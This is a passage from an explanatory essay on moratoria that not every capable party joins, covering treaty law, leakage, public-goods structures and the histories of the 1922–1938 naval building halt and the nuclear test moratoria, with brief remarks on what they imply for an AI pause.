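# Technology moratoria without universal participation, and what they imply for an AI pause

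## What a moratorium is, and what it means for one to hold

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, agreed or declared, that is temporary or open to review. Governments have used moratoria to stop battleship construction, nuclear weapons tests and commercial whaling. Biologists have paused experiments they thought too dangerous to continue, and some AI researchers want to pause development of the most capable AI models. Few of these halts have covered everyone able to carry on. If eight of the ten countries able to do something harmful stop, they could gain most of what they wanted or nothing, and the number that stopped isn't enough to tell which.

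A moratorium differs from a ban, which is meant to be permanent, and from a cap, which lets the activity go on up to a limit. A phase-out ends the activity in steps, as the Montreal Protocol does with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These categories overlap in practice. A moratorium that nobody lifts for forty years works much like a ban, and a cap of zero that members can later revise is in effect a moratorium.

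In arms control the word has a narrower sense. In a 2024 paper for the Singapore institute RSIS, *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy defined a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. Such a promise binds the state politically but not legally, though Cleobury thinks most states treat political and legal commitments alike once they have made them. The state can revoke the promise at any time, and there is seldom a way to verify compliance. Other moratoria are legally binding. The whaling moratorium, for example, was adopted under a treaty and binds every member that has not exempted itself.

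### Holdouts, objectors, defectors and covert violators

An outsider is any state, firm or laboratory that a moratorium does not bind, whatever the reason. Plenty of outsiders are harmless, because they have neither the means nor the wish to do the thing in question. The troublesome cases are of four kinds:

- A holdout is an outsider that refused a request to join. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have moratoria on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon) for weapons. China, India and Pakistan had not followed when Cleobury wrote.
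- An objector is a member of the regime that has used a legal right to exempt itself. One whaling rule of 1971 took effect for every member except Japan and the Soviet Union, which, as the United Nations treaty record shows, had objected to it.
- A defector is an actor that the rule once bound and that then openly left or resumed the activity. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a class of land-based missiles.
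- A covert violator stays bound on paper and breaks the rule in secret. Washington accused Russia of doing this and gave it as the reason for leaving that same missile treaty.

Holdouts, objectors, defectors and covert violators each call for a different remedy. A holdout has broken no promise, so members have to persuade it, pay it or put pressure on it. An objector is still a member and may later drop its objection. A defector leaves openly, so the others can adjust. Members have to catch a covert violator before they can respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, raises the concern that a government might sign a safety agreement with other states and carry on through classified programmes or private companies.

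### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Several of the best-known moratoria are based on treaties, and how a state can stay out of a treaty depends on how the treaty would bind it. The legal terms are fairly standard, and the definitions in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* mostly follow the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

A government normally signs a treaty first. If the treaty is subject to ratification, the state consents to be bound by its rules only when it ratifies. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, unless it makes clear that it won't join. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

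A treaty that many states have ratified may still bind none of them if it has not entered into force. Entry into force usually requires a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes ratification by a certain category of states. If the text sets no condition, every state that negotiated it must consent to be bound. A low threshold lets the treaty start without the states that matter most, but a high one, or a list of states that must all ratify, lets individual states block it. This is why the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force.

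A state can also join a treaty without being bound by every rule. A reservation is a declaration, normally made on joining, that certain provisions will not apply to the state that makes it. Some treaties forbid reservations, and no reservation may contradict the treaty's purpose. An objection clause lets a member opt out of later changes to the rules. Under the whaling treaty, set out in the International Whaling Commission's *The Convention*, an amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies the members, unless a government objects within that time. An objection exempts that government and delays the amendment for the other members, which gives them time to reconsider. They may well want that time, because a country that was ready to stop might not be if its competitor will continue. Lawyers also use "objection" in a separate sense, for one state's protest against another's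 reservation.

To leave a treaty altogether, a state must give notice of withdrawal, and many treaties set their own notice period. If a treaty has no withdrawal rule, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A withdrawal does not by itself end the treaty for the remaining parties, even if their number falls below the minimum needed for the treaty to take effect in the first place.

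A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A rule can come to bind non-members as customary law, but that takes wide and settled practice. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Global Public Goods Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), traced the weakness of international law to this principle of sovereignty, not to poor drafting. No institution can compel governments the way a government can tax and conscript its own citizens. Participation is voluntary even in the World Health Organization, whose regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them.

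The principle also limits how members can respond to outsiders. If a member commits a serious breach, the others may gain a right to suspend the treaty. An outsider cannot breach a treaty it never joined, so its activity gives them no such right. Negotiators who expect trouble from outsiders therefore have to write a remedy into the text, such as a matching clause, which lets members exceed a limit to the extent that an outsider has.

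### Compliance, activity and purpose

Saying that a moratorium held can mean three things. On the compliance test, a moratorium holds if its members stop the activity. On the activity test, it holds if the world as a whole does less of the activity than it otherwise would have. On the purpose test, it holds if the halt's purpose, such as the survival of a species or the slowing of an arms race, is still served.

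Compliance is usually the easiest of these to observe, but it is weak evidence of success. Members may comply because the terms require little of them. Barrett complained that negotiators had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, to get countries to take part. A member can also honour a halt while preparing to end it, as in Cleobury's example of a state that refrains from weapons tests but secretly builds up its capacity to resume them. Conversely, a small breach by one member may not harm the moratorium's purpose. The activity test is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the moratorium. If catches fall after a fishing halt, the cause might be the halt or a fall in demand.

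Free riding and leakage cause the tests to give different results. Free riding means benefiting from other people's restraint without sharing the burden. Leakage is the part of the halted activity that moves to outsiders, or into forms that the rule does not cover. A free rider may go on as before, whereas leakage means that outsiders do more because the members stopped. Barrett described how this happens through trade. Countries that cut their pollution raise their own industry's costs, so production shifts to countries that made no cuts, and the pollution goes with it.

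A hypothetical fishery shows how large the gap can get. Ten countries each catch 10,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 300,000 tonnes, which regrows by 40,000 tonnes a year (held fixed for simplicity). The total catch is 100,000 tonnes, so the stock shrinks by 60,000 tonnes a year and will be gone in five years. Eight countries agree to stop fishing, and all eight comply. Their combined catch of 80,000 tonnes a year stops, while the two outsiders still catch their 20,000 tonnes. If a share *L* of the halted catch leaks to the outsiders, the new total is 20,000 + 80,000 × *L* tonnes a year.

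| Share of halted catch that leaks | Total catch (tonnes a year) | Yearly change in stock (tonnes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | +20,000 | All three |
| 25% | 40,000 | 0 | All three, the last one barely |
| 50% | 60,000 | −20,000 | Compliance and activity |
| 100% | 100,000 | −60,000 | Compliance only |

Compliance is perfect in every row, but the moratorium fails to achieve its purpose once more than a quarter of the halted catch leaks. With half of it leaking, the world catches 40% less fish and the stock still disappears, though in 15 years instead of five. Those ten extra years could matter a lot if the eight countries use them to bring the outsiders in, but very little if they just wait. A moratorium can therefore miss its stated purpose and still gain time, which is what some moratoria are meant to do.

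Barrett reached a similar verdict on the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol entered into force, which was a success of a kind, but without the United States it would not materially reduce atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases. Barrett thought it might not reduce global emissions at all, even if every party fully implemented it.

### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

In the fishery every tonne left in the sea helps, whoever leaves it there. Many goals don't work like that, and the difference determines how much damage an outsider can do. Economists study the problem under the heading of public goods, meaning benefits that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what everyone contributes,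 and set out two other rules. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the contributions and *X* is the amount that everyone ends up with, then:

- for a sum, *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ;
- for a weakest-link good, *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ);
- for a best-effort good (Hirshleifer's term was "best-shot"), *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

Each country scores 1 if it stops and 0 if it carries on. If eight out of ten countries stop, a good that depends on the sum of the scores comes to 8 out of a possible 10, before any leakage. A weakest-link good comes to 0, the same as if no country had stopped. A best-effort good comes to 1, which is the full amount, and one country stopping would have been enough to reach it.

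In Barrett's examples, cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of countries' efforts, since it makes no difference where the cuts happen. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because it fails if even one country doesn't eliminate the disease. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccine was a best-effort good, because researchers in the United States developed it for the United States and the whole world now uses it. A single country will tend to supply a best-effort good if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the older term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and self-interest to provide a public good whatever others do. Pure best-effort cases are hard to find among moratoria, because one party's restraint is enough only if nobody else can do the thing, or if the others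 can only copy the party that stopped. Something produced during a halt, such as a safer method that everyone can adopt afterwards, is closer to a best-effort good than the halt itself.

The temptation to free ride also varies, and it should be weakest where a single refusal does the most damage, which is partly reassuring. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in supply is much milder for weakest-link goods than for sums, and worse for best-effort goods. Anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the amount they get themselves, while with a best-effort good, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to provide it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found that people's behaviour in experiments strongly confirmed this pattern.

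That reassurance applies only to participants who want the good in the first place. Some holdouts sincerely think the activity is fine, so they are not free riders, and a weakest-link structure offers no protection against them. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) made a related complaint in his review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which claims that international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement would be public goods. Anomaly argued that the public goods framework is appealing because it deals in outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, and that it was unclear whether people around the world saw these bans that way. A moratorium on a contested technology runs into this problem early.

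Members could threaten to resume the activity if anyone stays out. Barrett explained why this works better for two countries than for many. With two, each can make its restraint conditional on the other's, and the threat is believable because neither wants to hold back alone. In a large group, resuming may hurt the remaining members more than it hurts the refuser, so the threat is not believable. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, for example, after the United States declined.

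Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* puts bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research in a separate class, "mutual restraint", for goods that exist because countries refrain from something. According to the book's table, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced, these goods need no cost-sharing, but agreements to supply them are hard to enforce. Because the label describes only what countries must do, the distinction between sums and weakest links is still useful for judging how much one country's refusal harms the others.

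The total damage from whaling, driftnet fishing, ozone depletion and deep-sea mining is close to the sum of everyone's contributions, so a small outsider does little harm unless leakage makes it a large one. Nuclear testing is mixed, because each explosion adds to the fallout, but a single rival that keeps testing can defeat an attempt to freeze weapons development. The battleship holiday that began in 1922 was a weakest-link arrangement among the great naval powers. Any one of them could restart the race, while minor navies hardly mattered. Pauses in dangerous biological research come nearest to a true weakest link, since a pathogen that escapes from any laboratory may spread everywhere. Barrett classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good for much the same reason.

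People disagree about which type of good an AI pause is, both for the voluntary slowdown of 2026 and for proposals for a wider pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the most weight to AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity. If one such system anywhere would be enough to do that, a pause is a weakest-link good. If the danger grows with the number of developers and the speed at which they race, a pause is closer to a sum of contributions, and a partial one has some value.

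## Battleships, 1922 to 1938: a building halt with a rule for matching outsiders

After the First World War the victors went on building battleships, now mainly against one another. The US Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in the country's history, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured. Navies called both types "capital ships". In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships and scrap many of those they had. According to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the motive was partly domestic, because President Warren Harding wanted to take the lead back from senators who were pressing for disarmament. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy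 signed a treaty in February 1922.

Those five countries were almost the only ones that could have kept a battleship race going. Eight great powers had strong fleets in 1914, but Germany and Austria-Hungary had since lost the war and Russia had collapsed into civil war. The halt therefore began with nearly full participation, and outsiders became a problem only later.

### The terms of the halt

The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each power's total tonnage of capital ships. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches.

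The halt was a separate rule that barred the powers from starting capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with some exceptions. Britain could build two new ships, the United States could finish two already under construction, and France and Italy could start replacing old ships in 1927. Any power could replace a ship it lost by accident.

The treaty also barred members from building ships above the limits for a foreign navy, and from selling or giving warships to one, which closed the most obvious route for leakage to outsiders. If any one power gave notice of termination, the treaty would end for all five, so none would be bound by a halt that a rival had left.

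Under the agreement, the United States destroyed 30 vessels worth about $300 million, 11 of them still under construction, according to *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944), a senator's hostile account of the treaties. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* reports that Japan abandoned 14 incomplete or planned capital ships.

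In 1930 the same five powers met in London and extended the halt to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). France and Italy could still build the replacements they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. The other three agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service, though they could keep three as partly disarmed training ships.

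### Competition moves to cruisers

The 1922 treaty set no limit on the number of warships below 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, though the conference had tried to set one. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the dispute grew so heated that the delegates dropped the proposed limit. The maximum size soon became standard, and navies built "treaty cruisers" up to it.

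Walsh quoted figures from a 1930 Senate debate for the number of warships of all types that each power had laid down or funded between the conference and the start of 1929. They appear below with the 1922 battleship totals and the 1930 limits on heavy cruisers (those with guns above 6.1 inches).

| Power | Capital ship limit, 1922 (tons) | Warships laid down or funded by January 1929 | Heavy cruiser limit, 1930 (tons) |
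|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 11 | 180,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 74 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 125 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | 119 | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 82 | None |

The three powers with the smallest battleship allowances started the most ships. This fits the publisher's summary of *Warships After London* (Pen & Sword), which describes France and Japan using smaller vessels to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. But the counts overstate how much competition shifted to smaller ships, because they treat a small submarine like a large cruiser and include some ships these navies would have built anyway. The competition in smaller ships was also on a smaller scale, since even the biggest treaty cruiser displaced less than a third as much as a new battleship.

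A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits to cruisers, largely because Britain insisted on having more of them than anyone else. Part III of the 1930 London treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted that part. France and Italy were therefore bound by the battleship halt but not by the limits on smaller vessels.

In 1931, negotiators tried to bring France and Italy into Part III of the London Naval Treaty, whose three members had each limited themselves to 52,700 tons of submarines. Under the terms described in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Franco-Italian Naval Accord* (1931), France would have kept 82,000 tons, but the accord still failed.

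### Article 21

Under the 1922 treaty, a member worried about its security could only request a conference. Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, the matching clause, let any of the three members exceed its tonnage limits if new construction by an outsider, in that member's own opinion, materially affected its national security. The member had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it wanted, in which categories, and why, but could then go ahead without a waiting period or their consent. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same categories, whether or not the outsider threatened them, and all three had to consult promptly.

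The proportionate increase preserved the ratio between members, but it also meant that one member's response to an outsider could raise the limits for all three. The clause did not cover battleships, and the 1930 treaty had no similar rule for them.

Britain first invoked Article 21 in July 1936, less than six months before the treaty expired. It wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit instead of scrapping them. The United States said that it must "very reluctantly" do the same, the New Zealand Herald reported in *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. *Old Naval Vessels*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that Japan announced it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. Including submarines was a loose reading of the clause,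 because Britain had specified only destroyers. Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office found Japan's arithmetic unclear but its practical consequences not very alarming, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*.

In December Britain used the clause again, to keep five old cruisers. Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the navy, cited the "deterioration of the general international situation" in Hansard (1936), the record of Parliament. That reason was much broader than new construction by an outsider, but the United States did not object. Japan responded by keeping one old cruiser, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*.

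Both episodes were mild, since each government said what it was doing and the extra tonnage was old ships. But the treaty was about to lapse, so nobody had much reason to use the clause aggressively, and it was never seriously tested in the years when it might have mattered most.

### Japan leaves

By then Japan had already decided to leave the treaty system. The 1930 treaty had allowed it almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, where Admiral Kanji Katō, the navy's chief of staff, had also insisted on 70%. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi got the treaty through only with the emperor's support. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of his wounds. Over the next few years Katō's faction removed the treaty's supporters from positions of influence in the navy.

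On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. In the accompanying note, Saito called for an end to the ratio system and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934), Cordell Hull, by then the American secretary of state, expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

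At a second London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out. Few people in either country were alarmed, since their leaders expected to win any race that followed. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 lapsed at the end of 1936.

Britain, the United States and Japan kept to the battleship halt until its last day. Britain ordered two ships in July 1936 but planned to lay their keels in January 1937, as soon as the treaty allowed, according to an American statement reproduced by ibiblio. Congress had funded two American battleships on condition that another signatory started first.

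Japan's new battleships were much larger and more heavily armed. In November 1937 a naval yard at Kure laid the keel of the *Yamato*, which would displace about 64,000 tons and carry nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan kept the design secret, but it was not violating a treaty, because it had withdrawn with proper notice and was now an outsider.

### From 14 inches to 16, and from 35,000 tons to 45,000

The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It dropped limits on the total size of fleets but kept limits on individual ships (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Members had to announce their building programmes every year and give four months' notice before laying a keel. They also agreed to stop building heavy cruisers until 1943. Those ships had absorbed much of the competition in the 1920s. The limit on battleships stayed at 35,000 tons,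 but the limit on their guns would fall to 14 inches.

The maximum gun size would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the new limit by 1 April 1937. Britain told Japan in January 1937 that Japan would be alone in refusing, since Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan replied that it would not accept limits on types of ship without limits on numbers (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). It formally declined on 27 March, and in July the United States announced 16-inch guns for its two new battleships.

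This rule could be applied without proof of what Japan was building, and the consequence of a refusal was clear in advance. But it let a single holdout remove the limit for everybody, and it penalised the member that moved first. Britain had already ordered ships with 14-inch guns, and all five ships of its *King George V* class carried them.

The tonnage limit had a matching clause, Article 25, which applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A member that wanted to respond had to tell the others how far it would depart from the limits and why. The members then had to consult to try to keep departures to a minimum. Unless they agreed otherwise, after three months each could depart as far as it thought its security required.

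Other governments struggled to find out what Japan was doing. By December 1936 foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought a 50,000-ton battleship possible, and the British ambassador had information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns, according to *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936). A January 1938 press estimate of 46,000 tons and 16-inch guns, in Papers Past's *A Bigger Navy*, was much too low. When Britain, France and the United States asked Japan directly in February, it refused to give information or assurances, or to consult on future limits. Japanese naval circles later explained that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

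On 8 March, Hull (1938) conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship above the limits. He preferred a different article as the legal basis, but gave way later that month. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the members no alternative but to accept the reports. The British note invoking Article 25, quoted in the Wairarapa Times-Age (1938), used much the same reasoning.

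The United States at first wanted no new ceiling on battleship size. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that in the consultations of 12 April, the French feared that having no ceiling would set off building by other European navies, and the British argued that even a high limit was better than none. In May Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons and the existing 16-inch gun limit, but said he could go no lower. The three governments signed a protocol on those terms on 30 June. The tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted, and the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the main one in December.

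### Restraint, or an orderly end

Between November 1921 and January 1937, Britain started two battleships and the United States and Japan started none. According to the Naval Institute's account, historians generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations between the powers but did not end their naval rivalry. It is harder to say how much of the saving came from the treaties. Winston Churchill, Britain's finance minister in the 1920s, thought that national finances were the real limit on navies. Even without the treaties, exhausted governments might well have cancelled some of the ships, though probably not all of them at once.

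The matching clauses preserved much less. Article 21 may have made it easier for Britain to accept limits on cruisers while France and Italy stayed outside, and if so, that was its main contribution. On balance, Article 25 did more to make the end of the limits orderly than to prevent it. The building halt had already ended, but the article preserved a limit on the size of ships. There is direct evidence that the duty to consult mattered: Hull told the embassy in London that the United States had agreed to a ceiling largely because of British arguments. The new ceiling lasted fourteen months, until war broke out in Europe, which allowed the members at war to suspend the treaty.

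The matching rule also relied on a guess about whether Japan was exceeding the limit. The members treated Japan's silence as proof, and they were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to raise the limit even if Japan had been hiding nothing. Matching clauses for AI would face this problem too. Matching can also give an outsider an excuse. In April 1938 Japanese naval circles said that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, but the *Yamato* had already been under construction for five months.

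Walsh complained that the treaties had left the United States unprepared. While other powers built hundreds of ships, he wrote, the country "was lulled into sleep" by the idea of setting an example. His own figures suggest that the treaties were not what held the navy back. They allowed the United States to build more cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the 1920s, but Congress authorised eight large cruisers in the middle of the decade and funded only two. It did not authorise a fleet up to the treaty limits until 1934, or beyond them until 1938, when 28 senators and 100 representatives voted against. The 1922 treaty also let the navy turn unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were probably more useful in the Pacific than two more battleships would have been.

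The charge is still partly right. A treaty can weaken a country's will to build as well as limit its right to, and Walsh was writing about the will. The limits also held back the United States more than Japan, which was poorer. Hamaguchi had defended the 1930 treaty on the ground that Japan could not win an open race. The ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific also ended American plans for a major naval base on Guam. Yet in February 1939, more than two years after that ban had lapsed, the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 against spending $5 million on Guam's harbour.

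## Nuclear tests, 1958 to 2026: a halt that collapsed and one that lasted without a treaty in force

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them. They relied only on public statements, whereas the battleship halt of 1922 had a treaty with tonnage limits, dates and a withdrawal rule. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the heaviest testing in history followed. The five main nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s. This second halt has lasted thirty years, although the treaty meant to make it permanent has never entered into force.

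A test shows designers whether a new warhead works, so a halt to testing slows the development of new weapons. Most early tests were in the open air and spread radioactive fallout, which worried the public far more than warhead design did.

### A halt made of statements

In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a ban, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring posts could police such a ban. Eisenhower then offered, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

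Both sides rushed to finish their test programmes before the talks opened on 31 October. The United States set off 37 explosions in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union was still testing in early November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If the United States had resumed testing immediately, the halt would probably have ended in its first week.

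The arrangement had no agreed text, no inspectors and no common end date. The United States extended its promise not to test to the end of 1959. In August 1959 the Soviet government resolved not to test unless "the Western Powers" did, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). That phrase could include France, which was preparing its first bomb.

By December, American officials had to decide what to do when their promise not to test expired. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records one secret discussion. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that about 80% of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted to resume testing right after 1 January. Vice President Richard Nixon doubted that public opinion would let Eisenhower order a test within sixty days. Gordon Gray, the president's national security adviser, worried that the right moment to resume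 might never come. The country would then be in an "uncontrolled moratorium", bound in practice but with no inspection of the other side. If that was likely, he suggested, it might be better to accept the best inspection system on offer, even a poor one.

Nobody at the meeting had evidence that the Soviet Union was testing in secret or could rule it out. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, said that instruments should be able to identify underground explosions above a few kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Smaller explosions might escape notice, and so might larger ones set off inside a big underground cavity that muffles the shock, a technique called decoupling. Kistiakowsky put the cost of a suitable cavity at $20 million to $50 million and questioned whether the Soviet Union would go to that trouble.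 Christian Herter, the secretary of state, thought the uncertainty might even help, because a cheat could not know exactly what the other side could detect.

Eisenhower let the promise lapse. Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States now considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. Six weeks later, on 13 February 1960, France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara. The UN General Assembly had asked it not to, so France was a holdout. It carried out three more tests there by the end of April 1961.

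On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it did. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Within a week of the announcement, Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, ordered underground tests to resume. The United States needed until April 1962 to rebuild the teams and equipment for atmospheric tests. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, roughly one every two days, which is still the record for a single year.

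From 1958 to 1962 the world averaged about 74 tests a year, compared with 55 in 1957. Testing had been growing before the halt, so there might have been more tests without it. But the halt seems mostly to have changed when tests took place. The three countries carried out some before it started and made up the rest after it ended.

### Why the Soviet Union resumed

One explanation is that the halt collapsed because France, which had not joined it, was testing. Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, made this case in a note from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Note Verbale Dated 5 September 1961* (1961). It argued that the United States and Britain had done nothing to make France stop and had ignored Soviet warnings that French tests would force the Soviet Union to resume. The argument had some logic, since France belonged to NATO and its allies might have learned something from its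 tests. But the Soviet Union did not resume testing until four months after the last of the four French tests. Those tests had yields of 70 kilotons at most and could hardly have changed the balance between countries that already had weapons of several megatons.

American intelligence agencies gave more weight to military demand. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), Soviet commanders had been pressing for tests, most urgently for work on missile defences. In the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it had not done so by the summer, they decided to go ahead, probably in late July. By then, work on the test sites had been under way for many months. The agencies did not list France among the motives, but they thought China had almost certainly pressed the Soviet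 Union not to agree to a ban.

The other major factor was Berlin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the Western powers to accept a new status for West Berlin, and in August East Germany closed the border around it. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) tied the resumption of tests to Khrushchev's "extreme concern" that Western concessions were becoming less likely. Khrushchev himself claimed that Western threats of war over Germany had forced the decision, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a modern retelling of the news of the time.

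Most likely, military demand made the Soviet Union want to test, and the Berlin crisis determined when it did. The site preparations are the best evidence for this, but they are not conclusive, because the United States had been free to resume testing since January 1960 and a cautious Soviet government would have prepared its sites in any case. The estimate also has limits as a source, because analysts completed it within a week of the first explosion, without access to Soviet deliberations, and may have been slow to see an ally's tests as a cause.

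France was more an excuse for the halt's collapse than a cause of it. The Soviet Union had made its pledge depend on "the Western Powers", so French tests could release it from the pledge, and the United States and Britain could not prevent that unless they could control France. The halt was fragile even without France, because military leaders on both sides disliked it. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes how the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and Defense Department pressed President John F. Kennedy to resume testing in 1961. If the Soviet Union had waited another year, the United States might well have resumed testing first.

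### The 1963 treaty and the two countries that refused it

The three governments never agreed on how to inspect suspicious underground events, so they left underground tests out of the ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Instruments outside a country can detect most explosions in those places, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Only the three governments had to ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, and it did so on 10 October, just over two months after they signed it.

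France and China refused to join the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, when it moved its tests underground under pressure from Pacific countries. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Together they carried out nearly 70 atmospheric tests after 1963. The three nuclear powers that joined had carried out more than 400 before they stopped. Total fallout is roughly the sum of the fallout from each country's tests, so the treaty achieved most of what the public wanted from it, even though two of the world's five nuclear powers stayed out.

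The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, because its own members moved their tests underground, a form of leakage. Of the Soviet Union's 715 tests, 496 were underground, and all but two of those came after the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine.

### Forty-four vetoes

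The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France paused in 1992 but carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996. Both had announced that they needed a final round before they could sign a ban, which strained the negotiations (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). As in 1958, the prospect of a ban gave countries a reason to test first, but this time they rushed through only a few tests rather than dozens.

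The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Its negotiators worked by consensus, so India could block the text, and did in August 1996. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. By late 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified.

None of those ratifications has brought the treaty into force. An annex names 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified, so each of them has a veto. Thirty-five have ratified, and nine have not:

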